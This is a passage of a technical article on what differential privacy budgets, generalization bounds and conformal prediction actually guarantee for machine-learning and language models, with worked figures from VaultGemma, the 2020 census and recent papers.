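| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
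| 8 | 99.97% |

An ε of 2 limits an attacker to a poor test of whether someone is in the dataset. Raising ε to 8 guarantees almost no protection against this attack, since it allows a test that catches nearly every member and wrongly flags only one outsider in a hundred.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

In ordinary training, a program computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient is a list of adjustments, one per parameter, that would reduce the model's error on that example. The program then adjusts the model using the average of these gradients. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and leave a clear trace in the model.

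DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) limits the trace each training example leaves on the model. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version. At each step, the program picks a random batch and clips each example's gradient, shrinking it to a fixed maximum length if it is longer. It then averages the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the average and updates the model with the result. A separate program, the privacy accountant, calculates the total ε for a chosen δ from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the chance that a given example enters a batch.

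The noise has to hide one clipped gradient, so its size does not depend on how many other gradients are in the sum. But it is added to every parameter's entry in that sum, which is a problem for large models. Google's main private language model has a billion parameters, and the noise on each entry had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping length, which gives the noise a total length of about 19,400 clipping lengths. A thousand clipped gradients can add up to a length of at most 1,000, even if they all point the same way. The noise would therefore be more than 19 times as long as the sum from a batch of that size, whereas Google used batches of about 518,000.

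### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. Its model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, describes it as the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy at the time of its release. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report published that October, gives a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model from scratch on the 13-trillion-token text mixture it had used for its Gemma 2 models, in 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips.

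To test for memorization, Google sampled about a million training passages, gave each model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. All the non-private Gemma models reproduced some passages. VaultGemma reproduced none, even when Google counted near-copies with up to 10% of the text changed.

Its benchmark scores, in percent, were much lower than those of Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size:

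| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
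| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Even this is slightly generous, because GPT-2 scores higher on three of the six tests that both models took. On ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, VaultGemma does little better than guessing. It trails Gemma 3 most in factual recall, but privacy may not account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe.

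Work on larger private models in 2026 has focused on fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) applies differential privacy to models of up to 32 billion parameters at an ε of 0.5, with almost no extra training time. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presents a method for fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's own data. These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. The model still contains anything it memorized in its original training, and *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

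### A sequence is not a person

A privacy budget is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together. Some documents also appeared in the training mixture more than once, up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

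A person whose writing fills several sequences gets a weaker guarantee. Removing ten sequences one after another changes the output probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε each time, so the simple bound for the group is 10ε, or 20 in this case. Even two sequences raise the limit on the attacker's true positive rate from 7.4% to about 55%, and three raise it to 99.8%. The δ term grows as well, because each removal multiplies the allowances before it. For k sequences the total is

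δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ten sequences this is about 0.8%. With thirteen it exceeds 1, and the bound then rules out nothing at all.

The true protection is probably much better than this. If the 13 trillion tokens filled about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence entered about four of the 100,000 batches. Each time, it could shift the noisy sum by at most about 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. An attacker who had recorded every update would have to detect four such shifts among 100,000 updates, without knowing which ones contained them. A person with ten sequences would cause about 41 shifts, which would still be hard to find. A privacy accountant could in principle turn this reasoning into a proved limit for groups of sequences, but *VaultGemma* reports only the figure for a single sequence.

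VaultGemma does reproduce some frequently repeated text. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) tested it on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. The model completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture but is twice the size, completed 10.9%. In one case VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a long string of random-looking characters that no model could work out from the first half. Google's test sampled passages evenly, so it consisted mostly of text that is rare in the data, which a model is unlikely to memorize anyway.

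None of this violates the guarantee. In their announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data together wherever developers can tell which data belong to whom, but developers usually can't tell this for text from the open web. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect a home address that has spread to fifty websites, even though it may be what the person living there most wants kept private.

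### The census and its ε of 19.61

The US Census Bureau added random noise to the 2020 census counts it published for drawing electoral districts, and announced a privacy budget of ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Taken at face value, this budget barely restricts an attacker. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, calculated that it allows a true positive rate of 99.9999997% at a false positive rate of 1%.

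The Bureau had proved a stronger guarantee, called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which uses a single number, ρ, to limit a family of averages of the density ratio. It then converted this guarantee into an ε by choosing a δ. Gaussian noise satisfies no pure ε, because the density ratio grows without limit in the far tails, where outcomes almost never fall. Choosing a tiny δ therefore raises ε to cover events that make no practical difference to an attacker.

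Terada and colleagues skipped the conversion and calculated the limits on an attacker directly from ρ, which was about 2.63. They then looked for the pure ε that would give the same limit at each false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Proved limit on true positive rate | Equivalent pure ε | Estimated best true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% |
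| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% |

The last column treats the Bureau's whole-number noise as ordinary Gaussian noise. Its values aren't a proved bound, but they match earlier simulations to two decimal places. Terada and colleagues also found that the Bureau got 19.61 by adding the converted values for data on persons (17.14) and on housing units (2.47). Converting the combined budget once gives 17.44.

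So the bound was loose partly because of how it was reported. The same is probably true of other large budgets, including the group bound for VaultGemma. But an equivalent ε of about 3 to 4 is still a weak guarantee. The proof doesn't rule out a test that catches 70% of its targets with 1% false alarms, which would be a very good test. The proof also doesn't cover the numbers that the Bureau released exactly, such as each state's population.

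### Is a large ε still a guarantee?

Critics of large privacy budgets think the formal guarantee means little once ε is large enough for a model to be useful. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) argues that a small ε reduces accuracy too much for most data releases, while the guarantee at a large ε is "mostly void". Budgets also add up when an organisation publishes repeatedly from the same data. The paper reports that some deployments began with an ε of 1 or less and ended with two- or three-digit totals. Any protection that remains comes from the noise, and someone has to measure it by testing, which the formal guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

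A panel of 13 privacy experts, including Domingo-Ferrer, reached a similar view on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) report in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* that the panel agreed, after three rounds of anonymous scoring, that ε does not adequately measure disclosure risk unless it is close to zero.

Cyffers replies that the risk is hard to estimate with any method, and that dwelling on the size of ε drives people towards methods with no guarantee. The main older alternative is k-anonymity, which makes each record look the same as at least k − 1 others in the attributes an attacker might know. Combining two k-anonymous releases about the same people can identify someone. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, who favour an improved version of k-anonymity, concede this and also that no other model handles repeated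 releases better than differential privacy.

Defenders also point to experiments such as privacy audits, in which researchers run an algorithm many times with and without a chosen record, attack the results and count the successes. If an attack has a true positive rate of 50% at a false positive rate of 1%, the formula for pure differential privacy implies that ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9, before any allowance for sampling error. Audits and attack studies indicate the risk from known methods, and Cyffers argues that enough of them now exist to guide the choice of a budget. McKenna and colleagues note that an ε of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against an attacker trying to learn whether a record was present, yet noise set for even larger values of ε has defeated attempts to reconstruct the records.

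The protection a privacy budget gives depends on how much the attacker has to guess. Under pure differential privacy, the chance of guessing a secret correctly can rise by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the budget. For a random ten-digit account number, the chance without the data is 1 in 10 billion, and an ε of 8 raises it to at most 3 in 10 million. For a medical diagnosis that is equally likely to be positive or negative, the same ε allows the attacker to be right up to 99.98% of the time. An ε of 1,000 can meaningfully limit the attacker's guessing only if the attacker lacks more than about 1,440 bits of information about the record, as might be the case with an unseen photograph.

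The critics are therefore right about membership and yes-or-no facts, which many people most want to hide, because an ε of 8 provides almost no proved protection for either. The failed attacks are evidence of protection, but like any passed tests, they can't rule out a stronger attack that nobody has tried. An audit can show that ε is at least some value, but only a proof can show that it is at most some value. If these two bounds are far apart, the proof may be loose or the attacks may be weak, and a better attack could later show that the model leaks more than the audit found.

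### Does privacy have to cost accuracy?

Differential privacy also greatly reduces accuracy on images. Cyffers cites 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet for a fully private classifier at an ε of 8, compared with about 90% for the best non-private one.

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that for some data, learning without memorization unavoidably loses accuracy. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones. Suppose a million labelled photographs include 200,000 that are each the only one of their kind. A kind that appears once in a million photographs probably makes up about a millionth of all future ones, so together these rare kinds could account for around a fifth of the photographs the classifier will later have to label. If the label of a rare kind can't be inferred from other examples, the classifier can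 only get it right by remembering the single photograph that showed it. Feldman proved that each such example an algorithm fails to fit adds to its error on new data.

Differential privacy directly restricts this kind of memory. By the same calculation as for the attacker, if a classifier has a 0.1% chance of giving the right label when trained without the photograph, a pure ε of 2 limits that chance to 0.74% when the photograph is included. A better training algorithm can't avoid the limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy. However, a second and third example of the same kind would let the classifier learn the label without depending on any one record.

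In practice, private training loses much more than this. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts about fictional places, repeating each fact up to 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Trained without privacy protection, the model recalled facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even those repeated 900 times in total. The guarantee only protects single examples, so it would have allowed the model to learn a fact repeated that often. In this small experiment, the noise added during training prevented this, so at least some of the loss comes from the method and the amount of data rather than from the guarantee itself.

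They also had several models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5% and Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4%. The 2019 GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data probably didn't include the articles and VaultGemma's probably did. Gemma 2 2B, trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, scored 50.3%, so newer data can't explain why VaultGemma scored lower than the other Gemma models, though Gemma 2 2B's larger size may explain some of its lead. On AI topics, most of which are too recent for GPT-2, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%.

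The private models tended to write something false in place of what they had failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong answers more likely. Private fine-tuning reduced accuracy less than private pretraining did. For a 6-billion-parameter model, the share of supported claims about AI topics fell from 37.7% without privacy to 33.8% at an ε of 16, which was not a statistically significant drop, and to 31.6% at an ε of 8. A medical model trained this way could protect patients' records but make more false claims about their treatment.

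### Buying accuracy with more data

Developers can reduce the noise without raising ε. In DP-SGD, the noise in the average gradient hurts learning. It equals the noise in the sum divided by the batch size, so doubling the batch halves it. But if the dataset stays the same, each record enters twice as many batches, and the sum needs more noise to keep ε from rising. If developers also double the dataset, each record's chance of selection stays the same. The same noise in the sum then gives the same ε, and the average gradient has half as much noise. This requires twice as much data and twice as much computing per step.

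McKenna and colleagues trained language models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise, and fitted curves to predict the results for other budgets. Extra computing power helps only up to a point unless ε or the dataset also grows. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the gains mostly stop at about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and a model of 114 million parameters, whereas without differential privacy they continue far beyond that.

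For the same amount of computation, private models should also be much smaller than non-private ones and train on more text. At 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy, compared with about 10 billion without it. The usual recommendation for non-private training is 20 tokens per parameter, while the private optimum is typically between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and its final training error was within 1% of the prediction from a refined version of these curves.

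A developer with enough data can therefore make a model more accurate without weakening the guarantee, but that much data may be hard to find. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take one sequence from each of a billion people, at a "generous" ε of about 10. The world has only about eight billion people, and the most capable models have far more than a billion parameters. Developers could collect more sequences from each person, but each additional one would weaken that person's guarantee.

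## Do generalization bounds loosen or tighten as models grow?

Memorization can hurt accuracy as well as privacy, because a model that has memorized its training examples can score perfectly on them and still fail on new ones. A generalization bound limits how far a model's error on new data from the same source can exceed its error on the training data. A bound that holds with high probability over the random draw of the training data is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound.

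### Counting the possible models

Suppose someone chooses a classifier before looking at any data. On n random examples, the chance that its error rate falls short of its true error rate by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Training breaks this reasoning, because the training program picks a model for doing well on these very examples. If it has M candidates to pick from, one of them may have done well by luck. The proof therefore adds up the chances for all M candidates and sets the total equal to a small failure probability δ. Solving M × e^(−2nt²) = δ for t gives

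test error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the penalty is 2.2 percentage points. A million candidates would raise it only to 2.9 points, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

For a neural network, even the logarithm is enormous. AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 61 million parameters. At 32 bits each, they have 2 to the power of 1.95 billion possible settings. ImageNet supplies about 1.2 million training images, so the penalty is about 2,370 percentage points. Since an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway, the bound is uninformative.

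More careful counting would not solve the problem. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 after replacing some of the labels with random ones. The network reached 100% training accuracy however many labels they randomized. When all the labels are random, it can do no better than guessing on new images. A bound that treats every setting of the parameters alike must also hold for the settings that memorized random labels, so it must be vacuous for the useful settings too.

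### Short codes instead of few parameters

PAC-Bayes bounds can divide the failure probability unequally among the candidate models, according to a prior, which is a probability distribution over them chosen before seeing the data. The penalty grows with the KL divergence of the trained model from the prior. For a single model with prior probability P, this divergence is ln(1/P), so a model that the prior makes likely has a small penalty.

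The choice of prior matters even when a developer is only choosing a prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that the number of possible prompts can make a bound vacuous when the prior is uninformative and examples are few. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt chosen on 100 examples has a penalty of 105 points if the prior treats all prompts as equally likely. If the prior instead comes from a language model that needs about 4 bits per token to encode ordinary English, the penalty for an ordinary English prompt falls to 54 points.

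A file format can also serve as a prior. Take any code in which no model's file is the beginning of another's, and give a model with an L-bit file the prior probability 2^(−L). These probabilities add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P) becomes L ln 2. The result is the compression bound:

test risk ≤ training risk + Δ√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Risk here means average loss, and Δ is the range of possible losses, which is 1 for an error rate. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 2% of 100,000 training examples and its file takes 1,000 bits. With δ at 5%, the penalty is 5.9 percentage points, so its error rate on new data is at most 7.9%. If the file takes 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes), the limit rises to about 55%. At a million bits, the limit is far above 100%.

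For an error rate, the penalty alone reaches 100 percentage points when the file takes about 2.9 bits per training example. AlexNet at full precision takes more than 1,600 bits per image. A useful bound therefore requires compressing the network drastically without losing much accuracy. This is sometimes possible, because networks trained on real data tend to be much simpler than you would expect from their parameter counts. When Zhou and colleagues removed increasing numbers of weights from their CIFAR-10 networks, those trained with a larger share of random labels lost accuracy sooner.

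Zhou and colleagues list only one earlier non-vacuous bound for a deep network, a 2017 result by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy on handwritten digits, which required retraining the network to optimize the bound. Zhou and colleagues used standard compression tools to reduce a small ImageNet classifier to an effective size of 350 kilobytes. With a sharper version of the formula, they proved that the classifier's error rate was below 96.5%. Random guessing among 1,000 categories has an error rate of 99.9%, so the bound is non-vacuous, but it is far above the classifier's measured error rate of about 40%.

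### The first bounds for language models

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. This loss can be arbitrarily large, but the compression bound needs it to have a finite range. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) capped the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into every prediction. They treated each document as one example and trained a version of GPT-2 in which a small set of numbers determined every change from the random starting weights, so only those numbers had to go into the compressed file.

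| Version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Loss on new text (bits per token) | Proved limit (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.35 | 70.76 |
| Compressed | 10.53 | 12.12 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | – |

The compressed model has the first non-vacuous bound for a large language model, but compression badly damaged its performance. A loss of 4.35 bits means giving the right token a typical probability of 1 in 20, while 10.53 bits means about 1 in 1,500. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, so the guarantee had little practical value.

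In a second paper from the same group, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) removed most of this drawback by counting tokens as the examples, since a dataset has far more tokens than documents. They could then use ordinary quantization, which rounds each parameter to a few bits after training, and they obtained non-vacuous bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models, which write fluent text. With about 2 bits per parameter and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound was 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion parameters, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion. The more capable models got weaker guarantees because, although larger models generally fitted the data better, their files grew in proportion to their parameters while the dataset stayed the same.

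Counting tokens also changes what the theorem covers. Because tokens in a document depend on one another, the theorem bounds the model's error on freshly drawn next tokens in contexts from the training data. It doesn't cover new contexts, such as a prompt unlike anything in that data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity still matters because many contexts allow a wide choice of next words. Their estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, though across only four sizes of GPT-2. That makes it a reasonable indicator of general ability.

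### When data grows with the model

Developers rarely enlarge a model and leave its dataset unchanged. Compute-optimal training, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing power, increases both together at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, worked out what happens to token-level bounds under this rule. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, b the bits per parameter after quantization and V the size of the vocabulary. Their bound is

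test loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap

C is the length of the model's code per training token, in nats. Apart from a negligible term, it equals (N/D) × b × ln 2. Since compute-optimal training fixes N/D at about 1/20, C stays constant as the model grows, provided b does. The test loss is that of the quantized model with a little uniform guessing mixed in. For a typical model with b = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000, Finzi and colleagues take C to be about 1/9, which gives these terms:

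| Term | What it measures | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | code length times the loss from random guessing | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | how far losses stray from what the model's own probabilities predict | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | cost of mixing in uniform guesses | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | training loss added by rounding the parameters | 0.10 |

The total is about 1.8 nats, so with a training loss of about 2 nats, the test loss is at most about 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. The model therefore gives the right token a typical probability of 13.5% on the training data, and the theorem guarantees at least 2.2% on new tokens. Earlier token-level bounds had the square root of C in their largest term. Finzi and colleagues replaced it with C itself, which is smaller, by measuring how much the losses vary instead of assuming the worst case.

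They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate versions are public. For each size, they took the version trained on closest to 20 tokens per parameter and quantized it to 4 bits. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it failed to quantize properly. Across the remaining sizes, the bound on test loss fell as the models grew.

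Much of that improvement probably came from lower training loss, because the largest parts of the penalty did not shrink. At 4 bits per parameter, C ln V and √(2C) total about 2 nats for a model of any size. The curve that Finzi and colleagues fitted to Σ implies that the term containing Σ fell from about 0.28 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.12 at 7 billion. The quantization gap also fell, but it started at only a fraction of a nat. Even so, the guarantee strengthened as the models became more capable, unlike the certificates for images or the privacy budgets.

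The rest of the penalty shrinks only if the model's code grows more slowly than the dataset. Finzi and colleagues argued that this should be possible, because a model learns less new information from each token as training goes on. They estimated that the information in a compute-optimal model grows roughly with the square root of its parameter count. But they got this estimate by subtracting one code length from another, which does not produce an actual code for the model.

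### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) supplied such a code. The code records how to repeat a model's training instead of the finished parameters. The model to be compressed is called the student, and a second model, the teacher, learns from real data. The sender has both models. The receiver starts with only a copy of the untrained student and the same source of pseudorandom numbers as the sender.

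At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate training batches. The sender picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution, and records only its number. The receiver's copy of the student generates the same candidates, so the number is enough to recover the batch. Both copies then train on it in the same way, so they stay identical for the next step. The list of numbers encodes the finished student, and the receiver never needs the teacher.

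The code is short because a choice takes few bits when the two models agree. If the teacher gives a passage four times the probability that the student does, picking it takes about 2 bits plus a small overhead. Writing out the same passage could take thousands. The average cost of a step is close to the KL divergence of the teacher from the student, in bits:

code length ≤ sum over steps of [KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21]

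This formula doesn't include the number of parameters or the randomness of the data. The randomness is left out because the code only has to produce some batch from the teacher's distribution, not a particular one. The last two terms are negligible because each batch in the experiments had more than 100,000 tokens.

The bound requires only that the code exists, so nobody has to send a model this way. Finding the right candidate would take time that grows exponentially with the KL divergence, so Qiu and colleagues instead sampled batches directly from the teacher, added up the divergences and showed that the true code length would be very close to the total. The measurement takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

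The code takes around 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal language models, and less as the models grow. On English text split into single characters, the gap between training loss and the proved limit fell to 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million parameters. Under the same formula, a 4-bit code would leave a gap of at least 1.16 nats even if rounding did not increase the loss. With the dataset fixed at 2 billion characters, the limit also improved with model size, from 1.51 nats at 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 at 247 million. So the weakening that Lotfi and colleagues found for LLaMA2 came at least partly from how they encoded the models.

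*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by counting the internal features a model uses rather than counting its parameters. The proved bound was 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B and 14.84 bits for the much smaller GPT-2 Small. Both are only a little better than guessing, which gives about 18.0 bits for Gemma-2B and 15.6 bits for GPT-2 Small.

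The requential guarantee applies to the student, which learned from text that the teacher selected. To certify an existing model, a developer has to train a student to imitate it and then use the student instead. The largest models tested had about a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. Qiu and colleagues found that code length per parameter falls as a power law, and if this continues, the gap will approach zero. This prediction extrapolates from a fitted curve, though the bound at each tested size is a theorem. The trend also depends on a supply of fresh data. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, because the code kept growing while the number of distinct tokens did not.

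### After pretraining

These bounds apply to models trained to predict text, but people mostly use models that have been trained further. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the originals, because training for dialogue made them worse at predicting ordinary text. This is weak evidence about whether the chat models were less safe, since they are no longer meant to predict web pages. A bound for a chat model has to measure something closer to what the model now does.

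Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved the first useful bounds for this type of training, in which a program checks each answer and the model learns to produce more of the answers that pass. They trained a teacher from a 4-billion-parameter model without limiting its size. They then transferred the teacher's skill to a student that differed from the original model by a tiny update, with each number in the update rounded to one of five values. Only the update adds to the code length, and their formula implies that it fits in roughly a kilobyte.

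The tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The proved accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's and within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance, so the loss was moderate. But the theorem assumes that the original model was fixed before the training problems were drawn. If that model had already learned from some of the same problems, which is hard to rule out for public datasets, the guarantee would be weaker than it looks.

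The bound covers average accuracy on problems from the training distribution. Zhu and colleagues note that it fails when the kind of problem changes, unless there are labelled examples of the new kind. The bound also doesn't limit anything the checking program doesn't measure, such as a security flaw that no test covers.

### How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose a language model has a loss of 2 nats on almost all tokens, but on one token in 10,000 it does no better than guessing, with a loss of 11 nats. Those rare tokens raise its average loss by only 0.0009 nats. A gap of 1.8 nats is large enough for the model to do this badly on 20% of tokens.

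Some dangerous behaviour barely raises the loss even where it occurs. Suppose that at one point in every 1,000-token conversation, the model assigns 1% probability to a word that begins a harmful answer, and lowers the probabilities of all other words in proportion. The loss at that point rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, and the average over the conversation rises by about 0.00001 nats. Yet one conversation in a hundred turns harmful. No bound described here is nearly tight enough to detect such a change. Even an exact measurement of the loss wouldn't reveal it, because a slight difference in how well the model predicts place names could move the average by more.

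A developer could instead apply a compression bound to the rate of harm itself, by having people label the model's answers to the training prompts. If none of the n answers is harmful, a sharper version of the formula applies:

harm rate ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

When L is zero and δ is 5%, this bound reduces to the 3/n rule for a run of tests with no failures. For a model with a billion parameters, each encoded in 1 bit, L ln 2 is about 693 million, so proving a harm rate below one in a million would take about 690 trillion labelled answers. A test on fresh prompts from the same source needs only 3 million, because the developer fixes the model before drawing the prompts and the bound no longer includes the code length.

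Tests on new examples also give much tighter limits on average error than generalization bounds do. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are usually very loose and serve mainly as evidence about why networks generalize. The newer bounds are good evidence that large models learn regularities rather than merely memorize. To certify a particular system, it is better to set some examples aside before training and use them only for the guarantee.

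## What does conformal prediction guarantee on new and open-ended tasks?

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to determine how many possible answers a system has to list for each new case so that the correct one is among them with a chosen probability, such as 95%. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, this probability holds for any model, but more accurate models produce smaller sets of answers. On familiar cases, a more capable model therefore gives a more useful answer under the same guarantee.

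### From calibration scores to a guarantee

Suppose a model looks at a photograph and gives each of 50 skin conditions a probability. In split conformal prediction, the version most people use, the developer trains the model on one set of cases and calibrates it on another, here 500 photographs with known diagnoses. Each calibration case gets a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true condition. The developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at rank

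⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where n is the number of calibration cases, α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For 95% coverage the rank is 476. If the 476th score is 0.97, the system will list every condition to which it gives a probability of at least 3%.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new patient's score, calculated with the true diagnosis, together with the other 500. If the 501 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501 (ignoring ties). The list contains the true diagnosis exactly when this rank is 476 or lower, which has probability 476/501, or 95.01%. For any n and α, the same argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

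Now suppose the hospital demands 99.9% coverage. The required rank is 0.999 × 501 = 500.499, which rounds up to 501, but there are only 500 scores. The threshold is then infinite by convention, and the system has to list all 50 conditions for every patient. No choice of score would avoid this, because the new case has a 1 in 501 chance of having the worst score, which is more than 0.1%. A finite threshold requires at least 999 calibration cases for 99.9% coverage and at least 999,999 for an error rate of one in a million.

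By the rule of three, 999 tests without a failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. With 999 calibration examples, conformal prediction can guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.1%, because that probability is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. If the developer draws an unlucky set, the actual failure rate is higher.

### Coverage for each patient

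The 95% is also an average over patients. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are accurate 95% of the time but could be wrong for every patient under 25. If those patients make up 5% of the total, the predictions can still meet the 95% target by being right for everyone else.

Patients would presumably prefer 95% coverage for people exactly like themselves. Vladimir Vovk in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014 proved that any method guaranteeing this for every possible distribution of the data would give almost every patient a prediction interval of infinite expected length, which is useless. The result applies when patients' features vary continuously, as exact blood pressure does. No earlier patient then matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that outcomes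 for patients exactly like the new one differ from outcomes for similar patients. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome among patients with exactly the same features.

Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A doctor can achieve this by running ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5%, since errors on 0.5% of all patients can affect at most 5% of a group that large. The intervals will usually be much wider. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if it has to guarantee this coverage for every such subgroup, however oddly defined.

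A developer can guarantee coverage for groups named in advance by calibrating each one separately. Each group then needs its own calibration cases, at least 19 for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%. Guarantees for all groups of similar patients are also possible if there are many more calibration cases than measured features. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot will find it hard to define the groups, and may never have 999 labelled examples of a rare kind of request.

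### Deleting claims until the rest is correct

Nobody can list the possible answers to an open-ended question the way they can list skin conditions. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead make a single answer less specific until it is likely to be right. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, each claim gets a confidence score, and the system deletes those that score below a threshold. For each calibration answer, a person checks the claims and finds the lowest threshold at and above which all remaining claims are correct. The conformal rank then determines the threshold for new answers. The proof is the same as before, with "all remaining claims are correct" in place of "the list contains the true diagnosis".

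An answer with no claims left counts as correct. Without this convention, no threshold would be safe for an answer whose claims are all wrong. The convention also lets a system meet any target by deleting every claim, in which case the guarantee holds but the answers contain no information.

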